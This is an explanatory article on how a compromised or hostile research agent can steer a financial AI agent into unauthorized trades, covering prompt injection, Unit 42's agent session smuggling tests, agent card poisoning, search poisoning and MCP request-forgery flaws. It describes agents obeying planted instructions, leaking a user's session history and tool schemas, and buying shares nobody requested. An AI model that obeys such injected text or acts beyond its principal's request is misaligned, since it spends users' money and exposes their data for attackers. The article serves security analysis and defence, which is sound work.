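# Trust between AI agents as an attack surface: how a compromised research agent can make a financial agent trade

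## Agents, credentials and the scenario

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a trading interface, and reading the results. Some people now run several agents together, so that one gathers information and another acts on it. If the acting agent can spend money, an attacker who corrupts the information it relies on can cause it to place a harmful order under valid credentials, without breaking into an account or stealing a password or key. An agent that trades on a corrupted report is an example of what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

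### Ann's briefing

Ann, a hypothetical investor, has two agents. Her financial agent holds a token for her brokerage account and can place orders with it. Her research agent searches the web, reads news and company filings, and writes reports, but has no permission to trade. One morning Ann asks the financial agent for a market briefing. The financial agent asks the research agent to do the research, and the research agent opens a dozen pages and sends back a report. An attacker has influenced the report, which favours a small company, X. In response to the report, the financial agent uses Ann's token to buy shares in X, although she asked only for a briefing.

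The attacker could profit simply by buying X the day before. Ann's order alone would hardly move the price, but thousands of agents might read the same page and buy X too.

A tool is a function that the model calls by writing its name and parameters. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result as text. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, lists tools including one that fetches stock quotes, one that simulates an order and returns warnings, and place_equity_order, which places a real order. Ann's research agent would have a search engine and a page reader instead. Both agents may well run on the same model, in which case they differ in their tools and standing instructions.

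Brokers commonly offer such tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the broker runs an MCP server that gives a connected model a defined set of account actions. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. In Ann's setup, the financial agent could reach the research agent over A2A and the broker over MCP. Both standards define how messages are sent, but a correctly delivered message can still be false.

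### What a credential proves

A credential is a key or token that proves to a service who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorization). Clients of Interactive Brokers log in on the broker's own screen and authorize the connection there. The AI platform never receives their password, and they can revoke the connection later. Coinbase, the crypto exchange, checks on every call whether the user has approved that kind of action for that agent. An agent needs read access to see a balance and write access to place an order.

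In Ann's case both checks correctly pass, because the token is genuine, the account is hers, and she gave her financial agent the right to place orders. Neither check covers the reason for the order. A commentary in SC Media warned financial firms not to assume that the sender of a request is the authorized trader. Ann's case is worse than that warning suggests, because the sender is her authorized agent and the broker never deals with the person who wanted the trade.

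Some customers give an agent their password instead of a token. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that the bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab made clear that they do not allow such logins, and Wells Fargo rewrote its terms so that the customer bears the risk. A separate token is an improvement because it lets the broker distinguish Ann's agent from Ann, but the broker still can't tell whether the agent is carrying out Ann's wishes or an attacker's.

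A trust boundary is the line where data or requests pass from one party's control to another's, and where someone should check them. In Ann's purchase, data or requests pass from the web to the research agent, then to the financial agent, and then to the broker. Her brokerage token protects only the last crossing.

### One stream of text

A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account when producing its next output. When Ann's financial agent decides what to do, the window holds its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of its tools, Ann's request and the research agent's report. The model receives all of this as one sequence, so a command in the report reaches it in the same form as a command from Ann. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than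 a document. But the model learns this ranking as a tendency, and no mechanism inside it guarantees that it will follow the ranking.

The financial agent has no equivalent of a form field, whose contents a program treats only as data. If someone types "buy ten thousand shares" into the company name field of an ordinary order form, a properly written program will look for a company with that name, because the program's instructions are in its code.

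In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that a model reads as material for its task but follows as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page or a tool result, as it would in Ann's case. Gary Ang, a former head of AI risk at the Monetary Authority of Singapore, warned in The Business Times' *人工智能现可访问您的券商账户。您应该授权吗？* that malicious instructions hidden in websites or emails can make an AI connected to a client's brokerage account take unauthorized actions. Crypto Valley Journal's summary of a report by the exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist also mentions commands inside seemingly harmless data feeds.

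That article also describes the common precaution of putting analysis, execution and access to funds into separate modules with separate permissions. Ann's division of labour follows the same idea and gives some protection. Instructions on a web page to buy X cannot make her research agent place the trade, because it has no trading tool. The attacker has to influence the financial agent through the research agent's report. The separation therefore helps only to the extent that the financial agent treats the report with suspicion, and an agent that delegates its reading has a reason to trust the report, because it requested it in order to use it.

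### How much of the research agent the attacker controls

A compromised agent is one whose output an attacker partly or wholly controls. This definition covers very different situations that call for different defences.

In the mildest case, the research agent works exactly as its developer intended and the attacker has only tampered with what it reads. Anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or send an email can try this. The attacker has little control, though, because the research agent chooses its own sources and reports them in its own words. It has to come across the planted text, treat it as relevant, and include enough of it in the report for the financial agent to act on. Many attempts will presumably fail at one of those points, but the attacker can easily repeat them.

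The attacker gains more control by changing the research agent's system prompt or its memory, the notes it keeps from one session to the next. This takes either access to the agent's configuration or an earlier injection that got the agent to save a false note. Ann might then ask about bonds in March and shipping in May, and the agent could still work a mention of X into both reports, long after the original page has gone.

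An attacker may also run the research agent. Ann is safe from this while she uses a research agent that she set up herself on a service she trusts, but a financial agent that looks for outside specialists, over A2A or through a marketplace, could choose a hostile one. The attacker would then control everything in its reports without needing prompt injection. They could send honest reports for months before a deceptive one, and answer follow-up questions with a consistent story.

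Checking the sender's identity does not stop an attack through poisoned sources, because the honest research agent really did send the report. A hostile operator can write the report without any web pages, so screening pages for planted commands does not stop that attack.

### Hidden instructions and false findings

The harmful part of a report can be either a hidden instruction to the financial agent, such as "buy X", or a false finding, such as "X has won a contract".

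A hidden instruction in the report works only if the financial agent obeys text it should just have read. Even if Ann asked for a briefing and not a trade, the instruction can give an agent with a trading tool a reason to trade. However, a command is out of place in a research report, so a person or a filter can look for one.

A false finding contains no instructions and looks like every other sentence in the report. An agent that acts on it is doing its job with bad information. Ang remarked of AI errors in general that plausible wrong answers are more dangerous than obviously foolish ones, and this applies with more force when somebody has designed the wrong answer. A false finding leads to a trade only if the agent has a reason to trade on news, such as a standing instruction from Ann to "buy companies in my sector when they announce major contracts". A financial agent with no such mandate,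 asked for a briefing, will probably just repeat the false claim to Ann, who may then make the bad trade herself.

Some sentences are both a claim and an instruction. "Leading analysts advise buying X today" describes what analysts think and also encourages a purchase. An instruction to one agent can also reach the next as a claim. For example, a web page may carry a hidden instruction telling the research agent to report that X has won a contract. If the research agent obeys, the financial agent receives a plain factual statement with no command in it, so a filter between the two agents that searches for instructions would let it through.

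### Agent trading in late 2026

Financial agents like Ann's became a mass-market product this year. In late September, Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood was opening agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves over MCP, an option Robinhood introduced in May. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That would be about 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes data requests as well as orders.

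Whether a person sees an order before it goes out depends on the firm and the settings. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists trade approvals as "turned on by default". Customers can switch them off and let the agent act alone, but they still bear any losses, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes. Roberts described confirmation as something customers may opt for, but Robinhood's own page is the better authority on its default. It is less clear whether the default covers outside agents. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns only that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval.

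At Interactive Brokers, clients review and submit every order unless they sign up for a separate service, Autonomous Trading. The service removes approval of individual orders, but only within a partition of the account that the client funds with cash. To qualify, a client must pass a 12-question test or make at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode that requires approval. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* (November 2026) describes a more cautious pilot, in which selected users of Anthropic's Claude can prepare and place trades while staying "in-the-loop". The connected model cannot move client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

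Crypto firms differ as much as the brokers do. Kraken, an exchange, ships its MCP server with live trading off, and the user has to add it. Base, a blockchain network, goes further for wallets. In its *Approval Mode*, the user approves each transaction by hand through a link. At Coinbase, whether the customer is asked to approve an order can depend on which model they have connected. In tests over the exchange's MCP server, Coinbase found that Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation in the chat, whereas ChatGPT created the order in one turn. So a Coinbase customer may have an approval step only because of how one company's model tends to behave, and a new version could behave differently.

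Published volumes are still modest, and both figures here come from firms with an interest in a large number. Binance, another crypto exchange, reported that automated trades made up 3.14% of its volume in one week of October 2026, according to The Block's *Binance Intelligence*. Neil McDonald, US chief executive of the broker Moomoo, says in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that he expects agents to execute about 20% of his firm's volume by the end of the year.

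These products mostly connect a single agent to an account, and any split between research and trading comes from how customers set up their agents or from the outside data they use. Colin Edsman, an investor in the same article, runs several Claude agents from his laptop: one scans the market for promising stocks, another checks his open positions before the close, and a third writes a weekly performance report. Dean Ahrens uses one agent to sift data on options trades, score the candidates and buy the best one. Coinbase lets agents buy research from outside providers, at up to 5 USDC (a digital dollar) per payment, and use it to inform trades, but says that permission to buy research does not include permission to trade.

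Robinhood's sample prompts come closest to Ann's situation. One asks the agent to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". An agent with that task reads the open web and picks companies that few people write about, so little other coverage would contradict a planted story.

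## How trust between services is exploited, and what carries over to agents

Attackers used trusted programs against their owners long before language models existed. In the cases below, an attacker gained the use of a program's authority, and the receiving system treated the request as legitimate.

### The compiler and the billing file

The standard example of a confused deputy is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes it, with some inessential details changed.

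Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

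SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user found out the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler then wrote the output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

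It is hard to say which program was at fault. Hardy considers and rejects several obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might legitimately have access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but somebody would have to change the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared.

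He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Running the compiler gave it the user's rights, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. The engineers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which of the two it was using. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when the engineers later added the license for an unrelated purpose.

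Something similar can happen to an agent. If an agent only reads research and writes briefings, the worst a false web page can do is make a briefing wrong. Once Ann gives the agent a brokerage token, a false page can cost her money, even though the agent reads just as credulously as before. A developer who tested how the agent reads before it could trade would have had no reason to object.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL with the user's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging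 output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to give, and the file's name alone would not grant access.

This solution is difficult to apply to Ann's agents. Her financial agent gets the name of a stock from the research report and the right to buy it from the brokerage token, which is the separation Hardy wanted to abolish. But Ann can't require her research agent to hold the right to buy a stock before recommending it, because she wants recommendations from an agent that can't trade. The right to buy that particular stock would have to come from Ann herself, for example through a list of stocks she has approved.

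### Server-side request forgery and Capital One

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly. Many servers fetch web addresses that users give them, for instance to show a preview of a link. Such a server often sits inside a company's network, where machines that are unreachable from the open internet accept its requests. If the server fetches any address it gets, the attacker can give it the address of one of these machines. The server then sends the request from inside the network and may return the response to the attacker.

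A simple check on the address does not always help. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes two ways around it. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls a domain name that points to a harmless public machine when the server checks it and to an internal machine a moment later, when the server connects. In the other, the server fetches a permitted address, and the reply redirects it to a forbidden one.

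In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, used request forgery to steal customer data that Capital One, a US bank, kept in Amazon's cloud. The bank had misconfigured its web application firewall, a server that screens traffic to a website, so that an outsider could make it relay requests to internal addresses. One such address belonged to Amazon's metadata service, which gives software on a cloud server temporary credentials. Thompson made the firewall request its own credentials and send them back to her. They gave access to far more of the bank's storage than a firewall should need, and she copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

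The metadata service answered because the request came from the firewall server, which was entitled to those credentials. The service could not detect that an outsider had chosen the address. Later in 2019, Amazon introduced a stricter version that requires software to obtain a session token through a different kind of request and then present it. An attacker who can only make a server fetch an address usually can't complete both steps. This repair was possible because Amazon could give legitimate requests a form that forged ones would normally lack.

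### Salesloft Drift and the stolen tokens

Drift was a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Companies often connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, so that it could save visitors' contact details. Each connection relied on an integration token, which lets one service act in another without anyone logging in each time.

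In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to export records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce handed over the data because the tokens were valid and belonged to an application that its customers had approved. The attackers then searched the records for passwords and access keys, which people tend to paste into support requests. Google's investigators said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Later that month Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

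The attackers held Drift's tokens themselves and did not need to trick Drift into using them, so Drift was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. This makes the theft easier to guard against than the attack on Ann in at least one respect. The identity company Okta reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from listed network addresses. A similar rule at Ann's broker would not stop the harmful order, because her own financial agent sends it from its usual address.

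### What the receiving system checks

In each case, the system holding something valuable checked who was calling, or at least where the call came from, but not whom the caller was acting for or why. The table compares these cases with Ann's.

| | Tymshare | Capital One | Salesloft Drift | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with authority | Compiler | Firewall server | Drift | Financial agent |
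| Source of its authority | License for SYSX | Its own cloud credentials | Integration tokens | Brokerage token |
| What the attacker supplied | A file name | An internal address | The stolen token itself | A false or manipulative report |
| Who received the request | Operating system | Metadata service | Salesforce | Broker |
| What the receiver checked | The compiler's license | That the request came from the server | That the token was valid | That the token was valid and allowed trading |
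| What the receiver missed | The user had no right to BILL | An outsider had chosen the address | The caller was not Drift | An attacker wanted the purchase |

Engineers can attach a record of delegation to each request to show on whose behalf the caller is acting. In Ann's case, though, the record could be accurate and still not help. It would correctly show that the financial agent acts for Ann. The attacker would not appear in it, because they only wrote a web page and never sent the broker a request or held a traceable right.

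Checking why a request was made is harder still. Tymshare's operating system could in principle have checked whether the user had the right to write to BILL, and found that the user did not. A similar check by Ann's broker would not catch the bad purchase, since Ann and her agent both have the right to buy X and only the source of the idea makes the purchase wrong.

### Why checking the input is not enough for an agent

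The older attacks have fairly complete remedies once somebody finds the flaw, because an ordinary service accepts requests of a fixed type and runs fixed code on them. For example, a program can check whether a web address leads to an internal machine. In Syed's procedure, a server that fetches addresses on an agent's behalf works out which machine each address leads to and refuses internal ones. It does this when it connects, so that the answer can't change in between, and repeats the check after every redirect. A developer can write a test for each of these rules. The rules also hold however the attacker words the request, because they depend only on where the address leads.

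An order to a broker is also a typed request. The broker can check that the ticker exists, the quantity is a positive number and the account has enough cash. Ann's order for X rightly passes all of these checks, because the order itself is valid. The attack happened earlier, when the financial agent read the report and decided what to do.

The report is free text that the financial agent has to interpret. A developer could limit it to certain fields, such as a ticker, a rating from one to five and a short explanation. This is worth doing because it removes many opportunities to slip in a command. But a false rating of five for X would still be valid input, even if the developer also dropped the explanation. To reject it, the program would need a way to check whether X deserves a five, and if it had one, Ann would not need the research agent.

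SQL injection, another old attack, shows how much the fixed code matters. A program builds a database query by pasting in what a user typed, and the user types something that the database runs as part of the query. The established remedy is to send the query and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as code. Developers still forget to do this, and Akamai, a web security company, found SQL injection in an MCP server for the Apache Doris database. But the remedy works when developers use it. Agent developers have no remedy as strong, because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Researchers have tried to build a separation around the model instead. Such designs can limit what a planted command does, but they don't correct false statements in the data.

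The two programs also have different purposes. Tymshare's compiler had no reason to let a user decide what happened to BILL, so a good repair could take that power away without affecting honest users. But Ann wants research to influence what her financial agent buys. If she made it impossible for a report to affect an order, she would stop the attack but also make the research useless. The best she can hope for is to limit how much a single report can do, or to have it confirmed by another source before the agent acts on it.

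Agents do have an advantage over the older systems, which could not judge whether a request made sense. The compiler could not detect that BILL was an odd place for debugging output, though this was obvious to a person. A language model can detect that Ann asked for a briefing and not a purchase, or that nobody else has reported X's contract, and it can check with her before acting. This judgment could sometimes catch an attack that a fixed check would miss. But the attacker is trying to influence this judgment, so it cannot do for an agent what an address check does for a server.

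### The flaws reported in October 2026

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who filed the security draft under the name Syed, argues that agent systems have a weakness of their own where one protocol hands over to another. He calls attacks on it "protocol pivoting". In October 2026 the general press reported the idea, along with a list of well-known organizations in whose MCP software he had found flaws. Most of the flaws with a published description are ordinary request forgery, although much of the coverage treated the flaws as examples of protocol pivoting.

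The best-documented case is in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which lets agents query databases and other sources. According to *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the toolbox partly cleaned the parameters that callers supplied, but the HTTP client it used to send web requests followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could send the toolbox to an internal machine by supplying a path that caused a redirect, either directly or through a prompt that influenced the agent's request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google's repair added a guard against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked addresses. These are the standard remedies for request forgery, and they work whether the request comes from an agent or a person.

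The press reported Google's own severity score for the flaw, 8 out of 10. NVD had not published a score when it listed the flaw in July. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, shows 6.1 on an older version of the same scale. Google also based its score on the assumption that nobody has reported an actual attack. Both scores measure the danger of the toolbox in general, not how easily one agent can mislead another.

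JPMorgan Chase's open-source repository included an MCP server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetched content. By Mohiuddin's account, one tool checked each address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. Adding that feature introduced the flaw, much as giving the compiler its license did at Tymshare. Mohiuddin rates the finding as medium severity and says that the bank confirmed and fixed it.

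He also reported request forgery flaws to the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang, Indonesia. Weaviate had let callers choose which address its Google module connected to, and now restricts the module to Google's servers. DINUM's flaw was in the official MCP server for France's open-data platform, which fetched addresses supplied from outside without checking them adequately. Stanciuc reports that all three have fixed the problem, but relies on Mohiuddin's account for everything except the Google flaw. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings.

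The coverage also mentions a flaw that Rapid7, a security company, fixed in September. The flaw scored only 2.7 out of 10, and the press reports that give the score do not explain what was wrong. Stanciuc's list of five request-forgery fixes does not include it.

A different flaw in Google's toolbox is closer to Hardy's story than any of these. One of its tools retrieves healthcare records a page at a time and takes the address of the next page as a parameter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the tool attached an access token to every request, whatever the destination. An attacker could therefore collect the token by getting the tool to fetch an outside address, supplied either directly or in the data that tells the tool where the next page is. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), a record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities,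 rates the severity at 8.4. The attacker chose the destination and the tool supplied the authority, just as the user at Tymshare chose the file and the compiler supplied the license. Unlike in Ann's case, the attack ends with a stolen credential, which the owner can at least revoke.

### What five similar flaws show

In May, Mohiuddin argued that the weakness was structural, so teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. He sees the fixes as support for this prediction, and wrote that his argument "stopped being a guess" when a cloud company, a bank and a national government all produced the weakness.

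The fixes show that the mistake is common, but that was already known. CloudSEK, a security vendor, cites a survey in which another vendor, BlueRock Security, examined more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% of them vulnerable to request forgery. Both companies have products to sell, and the survey may count flaws that would be hard to exploit. But if the figure is roughly right, a random sample of 14 servers would be expected to include about five with the flaw. Finding it in five unrelated organizations is therefore unsurprising and tells us little about the cause.

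One possible cause is the design of MCP, as Mohiuddin suggests. Another is that many developers have recently written small servers that fetch things, which has always been difficult to do safely. *Otto Support*, a series of posts from the security testing firm Bishop Fox, describes request forgery in MCP servers as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". The survey can't distinguish between these explanations without a comparable figure for ordinary web services built just as hastily.

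The structural argument is still partly right. The developer of an MCP server may assume that its requests come from a respectable AI application, and may therefore check them less carefully than requests from strangers. Syed points out that a model writes the parameters of those requests, so anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the parameters. A server should therefore treat every parameter as untrusted, even when the agent that sends it belongs to the same company. This is enough for a server that can check the address it receives, but not for a broker that receives Ann's order, because the order is valid.

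*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, predicted that the July 2026 revision of MCP would eliminate weak authentication methods and session hijacking but leave developers to build the important security boundaries themselves. Better authentication makes it harder to impersonate Ann's agent, but attackers can mislead the agent as easily as before.

### Protocol pivoting and Vervier's objection

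Mohiuddin introduced his term in the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, which defines the attack as one where an adversary gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches capabilities that only another protocol offers. Mohiuddin argues that the designers of MCP, A2A and similar standards each assumed their protocol would operate alone. People now run these protocols together, and nobody has taken responsibility for the points where they connect.

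The preprint presents three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who can influence the tools an agent reaches over MCP uses other agents' trust in it to gain further privileges over A2A. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and gains access to tools over MCP. The third is a chain of prompt injections, in which text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does through another.

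The June draft describes such a chain in more detail. An agent reads a planted instruction, calls an internal tool because of it, and then delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent trusts the task as much as it trusts the first agent, and may then negotiate with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, notes that this is hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its developer designed it to do.

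The October fixes are good evidence of request forgery in real products, but not that an attacker has moved from agent to agent inside Google, JPMorgan or the other companies. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, states that Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems connected with those companies. But an attacker can exploit the Google flaw, and the JPMorgan and Weaviate flaws as Stanciuc describes them, without a second agent, by influencing one request to one server. As of June, Mohiuddin had tested his scanner for such flaws only on servers built for the purpose, and the draft leaves tests on real deployments to future work.

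According to the iXBT article, Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects to the term "protocol pivoting" because he considers the technique essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about the mechanism. The first agent obeys the command because it is in the text of the web page, and the second obeys because it is in the text the first agent passes on. Passing from MCP to A2A does not change the command or give it special power over a model. If developers could make models reliably ignore planted instructions, either agent would stop the chain of injections.

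The term "protocol pivoting" can help a security team see where to look, because it describes a route through the system, and the team can use it alongside "prompt injection", which describes what happens inside the model. Suppose that Ann's financial agent screens web pages carefully but accepts messages from her research agent without question. A command that it would reject on a web page might then succeed in a report, and somebody who tested each agent separately for prompt injection could miss this. The impersonation scenario also seems to involve more than prompt injection, since requiring agents to prove their identity properly would defeat it regardless of how the model reads text. But Vervier's objection is a useful warning against treating the route as a new kind of vulnerability that needs a new kind of fix.

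Ann's case fits the route only in part. The poisoned text travels from the web to one agent, then perhaps over A2A to another, and finally over MCP to the broker. But in the chain that the June draft describes, the compromised agent delegates a task to the next agent. Ann's research agent instead answers a question from the financial agent, and the attack arrives in that answer. A rule about which agents may give tasks to the financial agent would therefore not apply.

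## How a poisoned output travels from the research agent to the trade

Four things have to happen before Ann's financial agent buys X for an attacker. The attacker's text has to reach the research agent (entry) and influence the report it writes (survival). The financial agent then has to treat the report as a reason to trade (acceptance), and the order has to go through with Ann's credentials (action).

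### The four steps

The attacker has to publish a page that turns up when the research agent searches for, say, small shipping companies, and the agent has to open it. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested search agents against planted pages with fabricated but authoritative-sounding content. In controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned exactly the answer the attacker wanted. When the planted pages were mixed in with more than 100,000 clean documents, the attacker still succeeded in nearly one query in four. These figures measure more than whether the false claim reached the agent, because the agent also had to repeat it.

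OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the security team Zscaler ThreatLabz documented two active campaigns in which hidden instructions on malicious websites caused agents to make unauthorized payments and trust fake sites. When the agent that reads such a page can also make payments, the attacker doesn't need a report to influence a second agent.

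Whether the planted text survives the research agent's summary is harder to predict, because a summary drops most of what a page contains. The agent might quote the planted sentence, or obey it and write what the attacker asked for. It might also repeat a false claim, such as an invented large contract for X, because the claim looks important enough to include.

The poisoned report can cause a trade only if the financial agent either obeys an instruction planted in it or acts on a false finding because it has a mandate to trade on news. How readily agents obey one another varies a good deal between models and settings.

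The financial agent can make the purchase only if it has a trading tool, a token that authorizes the order, and enough cash in the account, and if no limit or approval step blocks it. Ordinary software can enforce fixed rules at this stage, however persuasive the research agent's report was.

The chance of a bad trade is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each term is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have. If every term were one half, the attack would work one time in sixteen. It would probably fail against Ann alone, but about 60 of a thousand similar agents researching the same topic would buy X. If the attacker runs the research agent, p₂ is 1.

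*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that 14 kinds of injection against a system of six connected agents had an overall success rate of 31.2% before defences were added. This figure combines very different attacks, so the rate for any one of them could be much higher or lower.

### Unit 42's two tests

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published tests on a pair of agents much like Ann's. A user talks to a financial assistant, which passes research questions to a research assistant over A2A. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Unit 42 used Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The research assistant was hostile from the beginning, so the tests start at the acceptance stage.

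A2A lets two agents hold a conversation and keep track of what each has said, which is useful when a research agent needs to ask which market the user meant. A hostile agent can use the same feature to send its own messages between the original request and the final answer, an attack Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling.

In the first test, the attacker wanted information. The user asked the financial assistant for their investment portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant forwarded the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of clarifying questions, each harmless enough by itself. The financial assistant answered them.

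In its activity log, row 10 is the request for news and row 28 is the finished briefing. The 17 rows in between record the questions and answers in which the financial assistant gradually disclosed its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. Afterwards, the research assistant's log held the whole session history, a list of what the financial assistant could do, and the schemas that specify how to call its tools. The history alone was valuable because the user had just asked about their portfolio.

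The log records the exchange as function calls and function responses, the format an agent normally uses for tools. The model therefore probably received a question from the research assistant in much the same form as a stock quote or any other tool result.

In the second test, the attacker's goal was a trade. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, either from public information or from an attack like the first. The user again asked for news. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" that had nothing to do with the request. In the log, the request is in row 7 and the proper response is in row 12. Rows 8 to 11 record four actions the financial assistant took in between, which ended in the purchase of 10 shares that the user had not asked for, made through its buy_stock tool.

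The researchers could follow all this because they used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only their own request and the news summary, not the instructions, even though those were in the model's input and the log.

The research assistant delivered the news summary the user wanted. Someone who checked that summary for planted commands or false claims might have found nothing wrong, because the attack took place in the messages before it. A filter between Ann's agents would have to check every message, not just the summary.

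### What the tests leave open

Unit 42 does not report how many times it tried either attack or how often each succeeded. The tests show that an agent can behave this way, but they give no value for p₃.

The purchase also went through because no person had to approve it. A Robinhood customer who keeps trade approvals on would have seen an unexpected order for 10 shares and could have refused it. Unit 42's test user was more like a customer who has switched approvals off.

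The financial assistant was already connected to a hostile agent when the test began. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as Ann does if she set up both of hers. It focused on A2A because the protocol is designed for agents from different organizations.

A financial agent could end up with a hostile partner in a few ways. Over A2A, each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do, and a host agent reads the cards to decide which agent gets a task. LevelBlue, a security firm, points out that a rogue agent can make false claims on its card to be chosen. The host's model chooses using only the cards, so it may pick the agent with the most attractive claims. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a more direct attack, in which the card itself contains instructions. If the host puts the card into its model's context without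 clearly separating it from the surrounding text, the model may follow those instructions while it is still planning which agent to ask. Unit 42 adds that an agent can earn trust legitimately and become malicious later, when its operator changes how it works.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself, which delivered each message correctly. The attack would work over any protocol that lets agents converse and remember, so a patch to A2A would not fix the problem. An earlier Unit 42 study came to a similar conclusion about the frameworks used to build agents. The team ran nine attacks on two matching applications, one built with CrewAI and the other with AutoGen. It traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design and unsafe connections to tools, so changing frameworks would not have helped much.

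Unit 42 wrote that it had not seen session smuggling in actual use, but considered it a realistic risk because an attacker only needs to get a victim's agent to connect. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that protect agents, and the report recommends several of them. Because this gives Unit 42 a reason to stress the danger, its statement that it had seen no real attacks is somewhat more credible.

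### How a demonstration became an "incident"

Some later articles describe a very similar attack as if it had actually happened. *The Relay*, on thesythesis.ai, opens by stating that a compromised research agent inserted hidden instructions into data and that a financial agent then made unintended transactions. It attributes this to "a report published this week", which it does not name.

The report is almost certainly Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*, judging by the wording of a news summary. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a compromised research agent "could insert hidden instructions" into output for a financial agent, "which then executed unintended trades". The sentence is easy to misread because it starts as a possibility and ends in the past tense.

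Cisco was probably describing Unit 42's second test when it mentioned these trades. The sentence about them directly follows a mention of session smuggling, Unit 42's own term, and Cisco presents its report as an annual account of the field, which would include other companies' demonstrations. Help Net Security gives no victim, date or amount for the trades, but it uses the phrase "documented case" for a different attack, in which hidden instructions on the software platform GitHub led an agent to leak private data.

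Claw Times quotes the same sentence from Help Net Security and calls it a "documented scenario", which makes it sound as if investigators had recorded it. *The Relay* is more careful further down, where it describes the attack as a proof of concept and says that multi-agent systems are still in a "pre-incident phase". A reader who stops after its first paragraph would think the attack had really happened.

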